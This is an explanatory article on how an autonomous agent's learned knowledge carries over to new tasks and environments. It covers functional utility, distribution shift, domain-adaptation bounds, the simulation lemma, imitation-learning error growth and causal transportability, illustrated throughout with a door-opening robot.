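# When an autonomous agent's knowledge carries over to new tasks and environments

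## What usable knowledge is and what can change around an agent

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions, without a person directing each step. Some agents are robots, and others are programs built around a language model that fill in web forms, write code or operate a computer. Nearly all agents rely on what they learned earlier, in training or on previous jobs, and work in settings that differ from the ones they learned in. In a new setting, their knowledge may help as much as before, help very little, or do harm. Researchers who study transfer, generalisation and robustness try to establish which of these will happen and why.

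For example, a robot might practise opening doors in one office building before its owners send it to another. The robot's *task* is the goal it has to reach, which is to get through the door. Its *environment* is everything it observes and acts on, together with the rules for how those things respond. This includes the door handles and the way a closing spring pushes back. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a learned one, for choosing an action based on what it has observed. After practice in the first building, the policy may amount to "where the camera shows a lever, press down and push". In the second building, some doors have round knobs and some open towards the robot.

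### Functional utility

Usable knowledge is anything an agent has learned or stored that improves its results when it acts. To find out what a piece of knowledge K is worth, an experimenter runs the agent on the same task in the same environment with K and without it, and subtracts:

G = performance with K − performance without K

This difference is the functional utility of K. Suppose the robot opens 40% of the doors in the first building with only its factory grasping routine, and 70% after practice. In the second building, it opens 40% with the factory routine and 45% with what it learned in the first. The gain has fallen from 30 points to 5, but the transfer is still positive because the earlier knowledge raises performance on the later task. If the practised robot opened only 30% of the new doors because it wasted time pressing down on knobs, G would be −10 and the transfer would be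 negative.

The success rate alone can be badly misleading about how much training has carried over. Suppose the second building has easier doors, so that the factory routine opens 65% of them and the practised robot 70%. The practised robot scores 70% in both buildings, but the benefit of its training is only 5 percentage points in the second, five-sixths less than in the first.

Real measurements show the same thing. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much agents gain from a *world model*, a representation that predicts what follows from an action. The agents proposed several plans, used a video-generating model to predict where each would lead, scored the results, carried out the best plan and then observed the environment again. On simulated robot-arm tasks, a vision-language model choosing actions alone succeeded 44.5% of the time, and 46.5% with one of the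 world models. A weaker policy succeeded 24.0% of the time alone and 44.7% with the same world model. The final scores differ by less than two points, but the world model added 2.0 points to the vision-language model's score and 20.7 to the weaker policy's.

G also depends on the task. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, who also use the phrase "functional utility", had world models generate practice examples for a robot policy, 25 for each task, and counted successes over 100 attempts. Examples from one model, RoboMaster, raised success at adjusting a bottle from 2% to 7%, and at clicking a bell from 5% to 68%. Anyone who had tried only the bell would have thought the model an excellent teacher. (Real examples gave 77% and 66%.)

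The score without the knowledge needs as much care as the score with it, because G means little unless we know what the comparison held fixed. In a task where the agent had to identify half-hidden objects, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that the agent succeeded 50.3% of the time with no world model, 53.4% when it consulted one about 3 times per episode, and 61.0% when it consulted the same one about 11 times. The gain was 3 points or nearly 11, depending on how much computing the agent spent on using the same knowledge. An agent without the world model might also have done something useful with the extra computing.

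### Why accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness

One line of research in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) treats an agent's knowledge as predictions about the results of its own actions, which makes precise what it means to check whether that knowledge is true. *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (Ring, 2021) gives the example of a person who knows that their keys are in their pocket. Knowing this means expecting to find the keys when they reach in. Similarly, for a robot, knowing that a door is unlocked means expecting it to open when pushed.

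Such a prediction often takes the form of a *general value function*, which estimates how much of a signal will arrive in the future, with later arrivals counting for less. If c is the signal and γ is a discount between 0 and 1, the quantity to predict is c at the next step, plus γ times c at the step after, plus γ² times c at the one after that, and so on. If γ = 0.3 and a touch signal jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the correct value is 0.43 two steps before the jump and 1.43 one step before it. A good prediction is useful because it rises before the signal does.

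Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, trained two such predictions of the elbow angle of a robotic arm while a person operated it. One rose before the angle did. The other only followed the angle, yet it had the lower error throughout. Kearney and Pilarski concluded, "Just because a prediction is accurate, doesn't make it useful." Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, add that a robot that detects a collision only after it has happened cannot use the information to avoid it. A prediction that only follows its signal is wrong mainly when the signal changes. Decisions depend on those moments, even though errors there barely raise the average error.

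A further experiment showed how the fault spreads to predictions built on the faulty one. In a square room in the video game Minecraft, an agent learned to predict whether it would touch a wall if it reached out. One version of this prediction used the camera image. The other had a single constant input, so it could only remember whether the agent had just been touching something. The second version scored better on a standard measure of learning error. But the agent also used the touch prediction to learn whether there was a wall to its left or right, and the second version led it to expect a wall on its left even as it turned away from one. The error for these later predictions differed only slightly between the two versions, so a designer watching the error would have missed the failure in both the touch prediction and the predictions built on it.

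One problem with accuracy is that it depends on the set of situations over which it is measured, and Kearney and Pilarski point out that nothing privileges one set over another. A robot's beliefs about handles may be 95% accurate in one building and 50% accurate in the next, even if none of them has changed. Kearney and colleagues instead propose examining the learning process to see which inputs have acquired large and stable weights. This separated the good predictions from the bad ones in the Minecraft room, a very simple environment that is still the only evidence for the method. The method needs no access to the truth, which matters for evaluation in large and open worlds, a goal raised in an ICML (2020) talk on the same theme.

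World models show the same gap at a larger scale. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys work in which a model's predictive accuracy often bore no relation to the quality of the actions chosen with it. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) explains how this happens. An agent that searches for high reward may seek out the few situations where a good model is wrong, because the error makes them look attractive. Another agent may act in ways that never encounter the errors of a bad model. In the WorldArena tests, Shang and colleagues combined 16 measures of video quality into one score. It correlated at 0.825 with human judgement, at 0.600 with the value of the model's practice examples and at only 0.360 with success when the model planned the robot's actions. They put only six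 models through the last two tests, so those correlations are rough, but *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the wider field, similarly concludes that visual plausibility is "only a weak proxy for control utility".

The reverse case, useful knowledge that is inaccurate, is the normal human condition. Ring observes that people's picture of the world serves them well "even if it is inaccurate and vastly incomplete". There is a mathematical version. Write V^π for the total reward an agent can expect if it follows policy π. Suppose that a model gets this one number right for every policy the agent might follow, and gets anything else wrong:

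V^π in the model = V^π in the environment, for every policy π

In that case, a policy that is best in the model is also best in the environment, a result that *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restates from earlier work. The door robot's model can have every wall the wrong colour and still produce the best policy. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced the approach, arguing that an agent with limited capacity does better to use it on what its planning will need. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) reports that models learned this way can outperform conventional ones of the same capacity.

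A model that leaves out whatever the current task doesn't need can fail when the task changes, because the values V^π depend on the reward, and therefore on the goal. For example, a model that ignores wall colour works perfectly until someone asks the robot to find the blue corridor. Accuracy that doesn't help with the current task may help with a later one, so how much of it the model should have depends on what may change.

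### What can change

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent learned from and those it now faces. The term covers quite different changes, and their effects on the agent's existing knowledge also differ.

| What changes | In the second building | What happens to the robot's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Dim corridors, a camera mounted lower | The doors work as before, but the robot may not recognise a lever |
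| Available actions | A replacement gripper that cannot twist | The robot knows what a knob requires and cannot do it |
| The environment's rules | Levers that need lifting | The familiar movement no longer opens the door |
| The goal | Lock the doors at night | Knowledge of handles still helps; the habit of walking through does not |
| The objects that exist | A keypad, a revolving door | Nothing the robot has learned refers to them |

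Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, build most of this into a definition. They want to test agents on games in which the rules, the rewards and the sets of possible actions and observations can all change abruptly at any point. Their example is a chess program that finds, in the middle of a game, that rooks now move like bishops or like kings. The other pieces still move as they did, so a program that held its knowledge in separable parts could keep much of it. Their claim that whatever the program had learned is "now moot" therefore seems too strong. Causal models, which represent what causes what, matter for transfer in large part because of this separability.

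Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) offer a more practical classification for agents built on language models. In *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, they propose evaluating such agents along "four dimensions of increasing difficulty". At the instruction level, only the wording changes, so the agent should book the same flight whether the user asks formally or in slang. At the task level, the agent meets a new task in the same environment, such as looking up information on the web after being trained to shop there. At the environment level, the task stays the same but the surroundings change, for example from one airline's website to another's with a different layout. At the domain level, the agent applies its core skills in another field, for example moving from buying and returning products to booking hotels and processing refunds.

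The order is a proposal and need not hold in every case. An agent that could handle a new task on a familiar web page can fail when a redesign hides the payment button. The definition behind the four levels also differs from functional utility. Zhang, Yang and colleagues call an agent generalisable if it performs consistently well, especially on cases absent from its fine-tuning data (the examples used to specialise a general language model). An agent can meet that standard because its underlying language model was already good at everything, in which case the fine-tuning contributed nothing that could transfer. They also warn that averages can hide weak results. One web agent scored 43.1% overall, with 61.3% on social-forum tasks but 14.6% on content management, which carried little weight in the total.

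### Risk and open-world uncertainty

People who know that a change is coming can prepare for it if they also know what it might be. If the robot's owners learn that 80% of the doors in the second building have levers and 20% have knobs, they can work out that trying the lever movement first will open four doors in five on the first attempt, and how long a door will take to open on average. The owners face risk, which means that they know the possible situations and the probability of each. If they haven't considered that a door might have a palm reader, they have no probability for it, and their average doesn't include it.

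Economists call this second condition Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Samothrakis and colleagues separate it from the two kinds of uncertainty that game-playing programs usually face. *Epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance that experience removes, such as not knowing which way an unfamiliar knob turns. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is irreducible chance, such as a latch that sticks on one pull in ten. Under Knightian uncertainty, they write, quoting Keynes, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Sridharan makes the same distinction for robots in *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models*. He says that much work in computing and finance is about finding the optimal choice under risk, over a set of known scenarios. Robots work under *open-world uncertainty*, where nobody knows the space of scenarios in advance, the best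 decision may be unknowable, and probabilities may not describe the uncertainty meaningfully. He argues for simple decision rules under these conditions.

The robot can assign a 5% probability to "something else" and keep calculating, as a believer in probability would suggest. It might then move slowly or call for help more readily. But to choose between actions, it must also know what each would achieve if "something else" were true, and the 5% doesn't provide that information.

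Open-world uncertainty also depends on whose point of view we take. The architect of the second building knows about the palm readers. The same is true of the benchmark that Samothrakis and colleagues sketch, in which an agent trained on ordinary chess would first meet chess variants and then poker or backgammon, with perhaps 5 to 10 demonstration games to learn from. The agent does not know which games are coming, but the organisers chose them. A test can only include changes that its designers imagined, so good results on it are weaker evidence about the open world than they seem.

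### Carrying over and adapting

The demonstration games also raise the question, for any claim of transfer, of how much the agent may learn in the new setting before anyone measures it. The door robot's first attempt in the second building tests transfer without further learning, while its hundredth tests adaptation. Old knowledge can help the robot adapt even if it didn't help on the first day, by letting it reach 90% after twenty doors where a novice would need two hundred.

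The two measurements can differ substantially. In a navigation task with 144 episodes, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that a video model trained on general footage raised success from 35.4% to 38.2%, a gain of four episodes that could easily be chance. After further training on actions and observations from other scenes in the same simulator, success reached 45.1%, fourteen episodes above the original 35.4%. The further training also let the model take actions as input instead of text descriptions, so the amount of data was not the only change. Adaptation can also erase an initial advantage. In the object-identification task, a newer video model with much more general pre-training performed about as well as the older one once both had trained on 40,000 of the new examples.

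The survey of language-model agents makes a related distinction between a generalisable *framework* and a generalisable *agent*. A framework is a method of building agents, and it is generalisable if it gives good results in every field for which a developer supplies training data. A generalisable agent does well even in fields for which it had no training data. As Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out, a generalisable framework does not guarantee a generalisable agent, though published claims often don't make clear which one the experiments showed.

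How an agent can adapt depends on where it keeps what it knows. Much of its knowledge is in trained weights, the numbers inside a neural network that turn an observation into an action. The door robot's habit of pressing levers down is stored this way. No single number represents the habit, and changing it takes more training. The second place is a world model, which holds expectations about consequences, such as that pressing a lever releases the latch. The agent can use it to evaluate plans it has never tried. World models are usually neural networks too, and some exist only implicitly in the policy's weights, so these two places are not sharply separated. The third place is outside the network, in written skills and memories, such as a procedure for heavy fire doors that the agent saved as text or code after it first got through one, or a note that the door on the third floor sticks. A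 person can quickly read and correct such a note, but it helps only if the agent retrieves it at the right door, and it may remain in the file after the robot moves to a building where it doesn't apply.

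## How far performance can fall when conditions change

Before moving an agent to a new setting, its owners may want to know how badly it could perform there. Learning theory provides *bounds* on this, which are inequalities that hold under certain assumptions. The simplest bounds apply to single decisions, such as how to open one door. An agent that acts over many steps needs different bounds because each action affects which situations it faces next.

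### A bound for single decisions

Suppose the door robot has learned a rule that takes a picture of a handle and answers "press" or "twist", and that the answer is wrong for 5% of the doors in the first building. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how often such a rule can be wrong in the second building:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½d + λ

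Two rules that the robot could have learned may disagree more often in one building than in the other. The divergence d is twice the largest such difference in the rate of disagreement, over all pairs of rules. A divergence of 20% therefore means that no pair's rate of disagreement changes by more than 10 percentage points between buildings. The last term, λ, is the sum of the error rates in the two buildings for the rule that makes this sum smallest. If that rule is wrong for 1% of doors in the first building and 2% in the second, λ is 3%.

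The proof uses how often the learned rule and the best single rule disagree. In the first building, they disagree on at most 6% of doors, because one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, and their error rates are 5% and 1%. In the second building, their disagreement can rise by at most 10 percentage points, to 16%. The learned rule is wrong there only where it disagrees with the best single rule or where both are wrong. Since the best single rule is wrong for 2% of doors, the learned rule is wrong for at most 18%. This equals 5% + 10% + 3%, where 3% is the best single rule's combined error in the two buildings.

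This bound applies only to performance with the knowledge, which is half of functional utility. If the robot's factory rule is wrong for 12% of the doors in the second building, the learned rule could satisfy the bound and still do harm.

The owners can estimate d without knowing how any door in the second building opens. They collect pictures from both buildings and train another classifier to tell which building each picture came from. If the best such classifier misclassifies 45% of the pictures from each building, d is 20%. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable, so in practice they would train an ordinary one and accept an estimate of d that may be too low.

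They cannot estimate λ this way, because λ includes the best rule's error in the new setting, which can't be measured without the right answers. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of those answers wouldn't need to adapt the old rule. Suppose the levers in the second building look exactly like those in the first but need lifting, and the robot has to choose between "press" and "lift". The pictures are the same, so d is zero. Any answer that is right in one building is wrong in the other, so every rule has a combined error of 100%. A robot that was right 95% of the time in the first building is right only 5% of the time in the second, and its owners could not have predicted this from the pictures.

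Attempts to make two settings look alike can run into the same problem. Some networks learn to discard whatever distinguishes the old setting from the new one, which reduces d. But *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a measurement in which the best joint error was much higher with one such network's features than with those of an ordinary pre-trained network. A door robot that ignored handle shape would detect little difference between the two buildings, but it would open few doors in either. Later theorists have replaced d with other measures of divergence, but according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), a term remains that usually requires labelled examples from the new setting.

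The bound is often far above the error that actually occurs. It uses the pair of rules whose disagreement changes most, although the robot follows only one rule, and it adds errors together as if they never fell on the same door. Estimating d from a sample adds a further term:

4√((2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

Here v measures how flexible the set of possible rules is, m is the number of unlabelled examples from each setting, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Ben-David and colleagues applied their theory to a classifier that sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative. They had v = 1,601 and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product. With m = 5,000 and δ = 5%, this term alone is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. They left the term out of their approximation and acknowledged that they had too little data for meaningful numbers. The theory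 was still useful for comparisons, because their estimate of the distance between two types of product correlated well with the loss from training on one and testing on the other.

They also calculated that, for v = 1,601 and a combined divergence term of 0.715, the bound on error is lower if the learner ignores the old data once it has about 3,130 labelled examples from the new setting. Beyond that point, even an unlimited supply of old examples would add more error through bias than it removed.

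### Losses over many steps

An agent that acts repeatedly can lose much more from a small change. To bound the loss, suppose two environments have the same states, actions and rewards, and differ only in how likely each action is to lead to each next state. For each state and action, add up the absolute differences between these probabilities, and let e be the largest such sum. If pushing a door opens it 90% of the time in one building and 89% in the other, the probabilities of "open" and "shut" each differ by 0.01, so the sum is 0.02.

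Let g be the discount factor, here applied to rewards, and let Vmax be the largest total reward available. The value of a fixed policy then differs between the environments by at most

g·e·Vmax / (2(1 − g))

With g = 0.95, e = 0.02 and Vmax = 20, this gives 3.8, or 19% of the maximum. In a single step, 1% of the probability (half of e) moves from one outcome to another. At worst, this replaces the best possible future with a worthless one, for a loss of 0.95 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.19. (*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the same reasoning.) The same loss can occur at every later step, weighted by 0.95, 0.95² and so on. Including the weight of 1 for the first step, the weights sum to 20, so the total loss is at most 20 × 0.19 = 3.8.

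This result, the *simulation lemma*, overstates the loss because it counts some of it more than once, as if a robot that had already fallen down the stairs could fall again at the next step. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived the exact limit, which for these numbers is about 3.19. The loss reaches this limit in their example, where the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever in one environment, but in the other has a 1% chance at each step of entering a state where it never earns anything again. The gap between the two formulas widens quickly as the change grows. For e = 0.2, the older one gives 38, even though the loss cannot exceed 20, while the exact limit is about 13.1.

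Both figures compare one policy in two environments. The owners may care more about *regret*, the expected value an agent loses by not following the best policy for its environment. Lobel and Parr show that if an agent follows the best policy for the old environment, its regret in the new one is at most twice the limit for a fixed policy, or about 6.4 here. The limit doubles because the agent's policy can be worth less in the new environment than in the old one, while the best policy for the new environment can be worth more.

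Since e covers every state and action, one badly changed lock can make the guarantee useless, even for a robot that never uses that door. A version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the change over the states and actions that the policy reaches. This can make the limit much smaller, but the limit then applies only to that policy. If a new task requires the robot to use that door, someone has to recalculate the limit.

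### How an agent's own errors compound

An agent can also cause a distribution shift in an environment that hasn't changed. Suppose a robot learns to drive down a corridor from recordings of a person who always stays in the middle. A small steering error takes the robot closer to the wall than the person ever went. It has no examples of what to do there, so it is more likely to make another error, which takes it closer still.

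*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that when a robot learns by imitating a demonstrator, the extra loss from its mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. If the robot chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator met, the chance that it makes a first mistake during a task of T steps is at most εT. After that mistake it may do badly for up to T steps, losing at most 1 per step, so the expected extra loss is at most T²ε. With an error rate of 0.1%, this bound is 10 for a task of 100 steps and 40 for a task of 200.

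Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting examples from situations the learner itself reaches. Their method, DAgger, starts with a policy trained on demonstrations. The learner runs its policy, an expert states what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the learner retrains on all the examples so far. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

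If the expert can steer back to the middle of the corridor within a few steps, u stays small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong turn sends the robot down the stairs, u can be as large as T, and the loss again grows quadratically. The guarantee also requires an expert who will answer throughout training and a policy that can imitate the expert well across all the situations collected.

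Even without such corrections, the gap between the agent's reward and the expert's can grow more slowly than quadratically. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied agents that learn only from recordings of an expert, using a training loss that heavily penalises giving a low probability to the expert's action. They proved that, for a given number of demonstrations, the reward gap grows at most linearly with the task's length if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, one rule covers every step, and the learner can represent the expert's rule. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap as a share of the possible reward did not grow as the tasks became longer.

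Error can be much worse for robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as forces and angles. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that error can grow exponentially with the task's length, even in stable systems, where the effects of a disturbance die away on their own. Their proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, whose corrections would destabilise the other system. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. On a system they built to be difficult, random actions eventually did better than every learned policy they tested.

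The theorem covers smooth policies that choose one action at a time from the current state, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. Policies that commit to a short sequence of actions can avoid exponential growth in error, as can policies trained on demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out such growth. This doesn't contradict the walking-robot experiment, because Simchowitz and colleagues proved that bad cases exist, and the simulated walker need not be one of them.

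### No free lunch, and situations that never occurred before

All of these guarantees assume some relation between the old setting and the new one. The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, show why such an assumption is unavoidable. If the robot faces three doors it has never seen, and each opens by either pressing or twisting, there are eight possible combinations of right answers. Whatever the robot predicts, it will get all three right in one combination, two right in three combinations, one right in another three, and none right in the last. Its average over the eight combinations is one and a half out of three, the same as guessing. This holds for every way of learning from earlier doors, including one that always predicts the opposite of what it has observed.

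The theorems rule out a method that generalises well whatever the world is like. They do not show that no learning method is better than another, or that general competence is impossible, as some people conclude. The average gives equal weight to every combination, including those in which two identical levers on the same corridor work in opposite ways. Real buildings are not like that, partly because many of them use the same mechanisms. Ben-David and colleagues face the same limit. Because they assume no particular relation between the two settings, they can bound the error only relative to that of the best joint rule, and λ stands for how much the settings have in common.

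The guarantees rule out very little when the new setting contains situations that never occurred in the old one. Suppose 20% of the doors in the second building have paddle handles and the first building had none. Two of the robot's possible rules might agree about every lever and knob but disagree about every paddle. Their rate of disagreement rises from 0% in the first building to 20% in the second, so ½d is at least 20 points. The bound is still true, but it allows the robot to be wrong about every paddle. A keypad would be worse, because the theorem applies only to problems with two answers, and typing a code is neither "press" nor "twist".

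Under open-world uncertainty the owners cannot make even this calculation, and more pictures from the first building won't help. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes one guarantee that assumes errors are rare in the part of the new setting that the old one gives no information about. This assumption may be reasonable for some doors, but it takes for granted much of what the owners wanted to find out. The simulation lemma has a similar weakness, because it needs a limit on e in states the agent may never have visited.

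### Whether old results predict new ones

Bounds describe the worst case, but performance in practice may follow a much more regular pattern. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 image classifiers. They trained many kinds of models on one collection of images, then measured each model's accuracy on new images from the same source and on images from a different one. They plotted the two accuracies against each other on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%.

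In many cases, plotting models' accuracy in the new setting against their accuracy in the old one gave an almost straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and a later re-creation of its test set. It accounted for 98.4% for satellite images from later years, scored on the region where each model did worst. Accuracy usually fell in the new setting, but by a predictable amount, and models that did better in the old setting nearly always did better in the new one. The trend was weaker for wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, where the line accounted for 88.1% of the variation between models previously trained on ImageNet and 53.6% between models without that training.

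Miller and colleagues also reported clear exceptions. Models trained to detect tumours in tissue samples from some hospitals were tested on samples from another. Those with 95% accuracy at the old hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one, so accuracy at the old hospitals would have been almost useless for choosing a model.

Higher accuracy under familiar conditions can even go with lower accuracy under new ones. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten networks many times on the tumour images, varying the random starting point and the length of training. They also used a method that pushes models to rely on different features. Among models built on the same network, accuracy at the new hospital often rose as accuracy at the old ones fell. They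 found similar trade-offs, to differing extents, in four of five other datasets.

Teney and colleagues attribute the reversal to features that raise accuracy in one setting and lower it in another. If most landbirds in the training photographs stand in front of trees, a model can gain accuracy by relying on the trees, but it will then lose accuracy on landbirds photographed over water. Earlier studies could miss the effect because of which models they compared. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models with one fixed length of training and plotted all ten networks together, the reversal was no longer visible. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the relation can also become negative when wrong labels in the training data combine with irrelevant features that the model can use to memorise them.

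For language models, most evidence suggests that better performance on familiar data goes with better performance on unfamiliar data. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats this relation as so routine that it subtracts the effect of performance on familiar data before comparing results on different unfamiliar sets. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's prediction error on familiar text was a better guide to its error on unfamiliar data than geometric properties of its internal representations were. Both papers measure prediction or fine-tuned performance on fixed test sets, so neither tests an agent whose actions change what it encounters next.

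Agents built on language models appear less regular. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which the correlation between rankings on different benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. In the planning part of a separate competition, teams' public and private rankings correlated, but private scores averaged 11.3 points lower. A ranking can therefore carry over when the score doesn't, which is not enough for someone who needs a robot to open 90% of doors.

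Results from the old setting are a sensible first guide when the new setting differs mildly and the candidates differ widely in overall quality. They are a poor guide to choosing among candidates that all do well in the old setting, especially if a shortcut that worked there may fail in the new one. To find out which case applies, an agent's owners need labeled examples where the shortcut fails, and a handful may not be enough. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), researchers chose between corrected image classifiers using validation data with very few such examples. There were as few as two, so a model could get both right by luck. The validation scores were consistently too high, and for one set of celebrity photographs they led the researchers to choose a model that did worse on the final test than another available model.

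## Why knowledge of causes survives where correlations fail

Suppose the door robot has to predict whether each door opens towards it or away from it, and half the doors open each way. It can use the colour of the sign on the door or the position of the hinge. In the first building, the robot predicts correctly for 95% of doors if it uses the sign and 90% if it uses the hinge, because its camera misreads one hinge in ten. In the second building, another decorator used the same two colours the other way round. The robot is now right for only 5% of doors if it uses the sign, but still 90% if it uses the hinge.

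A robot that keeps whichever rule did better in training will follow the sign, and after the move it will misjudge 95 of every 100 doors. Combining the two cues doesn't help. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 14% of the doors in the first building, and the sign is right in about two-thirds of those cases, so the most accurate combined rule for that building is to follow the sign every time.

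More data from the first building wouldn't change this, because the sign is the better guide there. Pictures from the second building would show that something had changed, since the cues disagree about 86% of doors. But the cues would disagree just as often if the sign had stayed reliable and the hinge had become wrong nine times in ten. To judge whether the sign or the hinge is more likely to have become unreliable, the robot needs to know about causes. The hinge makes the door swing one way, whereas a decorator chose the sign's colour after seeing how the door opened, and another decorator could easily choose differently.

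### Interventions, causal models and transportability

An *intervention* is a change that someone makes to one part of a system from outside, such as repainting a sign. Suppose the first decorator used green for doors that open towards the robot. Of the doors that already have green signs, 95% open towards it. If someone picks doors at random and paints their signs green, only half of those doors will open towards the robot, because painting a sign doesn't change how the door opens. The usual notation for this intervention is do(sign = green).

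A *causal model* predicts both figures. It consists of a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and a probability for each variable given its direct causes. In the first building the arrows run from hinge to direction and from direction to sign, so the probability of any combination is

P(hinge) × P(direction | hinge) × P(sign | direction)

To predict what repainting does, we delete the last factor, set the sign to the chosen colour and leave the other two factors alone. The second decorator's colour scheme also changes only the last factor. A robot that stores the factors separately can therefore keep the first two when it moves, while one that has only learned "green means towards me" cannot reuse that rule. Causal knowledge can still go out of date. If the second building had an unfamiliar hinge design, the middle factor would change, and the robot's knowledge of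 hinges would fail too.

Data from one building usually can't show which variable causes which. Another building could have motorised doors that respond to the colour of the sign, so that the sign determines which way the door opens, and still produce exactly the same frequencies as the first. Repainting a sign would reverse a motorised door but not an ordinary one, and a robot that has only watched doors open can't tell which kind it has been watching.

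Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl's *transportability theory* describes which findings carry over from one setting to another, given stated causal assumptions. The user supplies a causal diagram, data from the old setting, and whatever they know about the new one, including which mechanisms may differ. They can then use the theory to determine whether this is enough to calculate the result of an action in the new setting.

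Suppose a hard push opens 90% of light doors and 50% of heavy ones. In the first building 80% of the doors are light, so a hard push opens 82% of them all. If the second building differs only in that 25% of its doors are light, the owners can reweight the old results and predict a success rate of 60% without testing any doors there. If the latches may differ too, the old results aren't enough to predict the rate, and someone has to test some of the new doors.

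With transportability theory, people can therefore work out what follows from causal assumptions they already hold. As Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, the theory doesn't show that an agent needs causal knowledge. A neural network might cope with a change because of other tendencies, such as a preference for simple patterns. Richens and Everitt wanted to know whether an agent that copes with many changes must have learned the causes, however its designers built and trained it.

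### Recovering a causal model from an agent's decisions

The proof uses a *policy oracle*, an imaginary device that takes a description of a change to the environment and returns the agent's policy for it. An experimenter can consult the oracle as often as they like. The experimenter knows which variables exist and how much each outcome is worth to the agent, but sees only the agent's decisions.

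To illustrate the method, suppose the robot must choose between pushing a fire door and taking a detour. It can't see the fire alarm or the door's magnetic lock. Pushing is worth 1 if the lock is released and 0 if it is engaged, and the detour is always worth 0.4. The experimenter wants to know whether the alarm affects the lock.

In the first environment described, someone has set off the alarm, and the agent chooses to push. In the second, someone is holding the lock shut, and the agent chooses the detour. The remaining environments are mixtures of the two, in which someone sets off the alarm with probability q and otherwise someone holds the lock shut. If the alarm releases the lock with probability p, pushing is worth q × p. The best decision changes from detour to push when q × p = 0.4, so if the agent switches at q = 0.444, p must be 0.4 / 0.444, or about 90%.

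The experimenter repeats this with the alarm forced off, this time mixing in cases where someone holds the lock open. Pushing is then worth q × p + (1 − q). If the agent switches at q = 0.667, the lock is released 10% of the time without the alarm. Setting off the alarm raises the chance of release from 10% to 90%, so the alarm affects the lock. Because these causal diagrams contain no loops, the lock cannot also set off the alarm. Another round of questions, with the alarm left alone, shows how often it sounds. The experimenter has then recovered the whole causal model without observing the alarm or the lock.

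Richens and Everitt generalised this procedure by working backwards from the variables that directly affect the agent's results to the causes of those variables. They proved three theorems:

- Theorem 1 is about agents that always choose the best decision. Their policies under all the permitted interventions, and all mixtures of them, determine the causal diagram and every probability for the variables that influence the result. This holds for almost all decision problems that meet the paper's conditions. The exceptions need finely tuned numbers, as when a variable changes how widely the results vary but leaves their average exactly the same.
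- Theorem 2 is about agents with some regret, the value lost by not following the best policy. The experimenter can still recover an approximate model, and for small regret the error in each probability grows in proportion to the regret. They may miss weak causal links, but they will not find links that don't exist.
- Theorem 3 goes in the other direction. Anyone with the true causal model can work out the best policy for any intervention on its variables, and for any goal defined over them. If the model is slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to its error.

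The fire door example shows why Theorem 2 holds. An agent that is allowed to lose up to 0.02 can switch from detour to push at any q between 0.422 and 0.467, because the two decisions are worth nearly the same in that range. The experimenter would therefore estimate the chance of release at somewhere between 86% and 95%, when the true figure is 90%.

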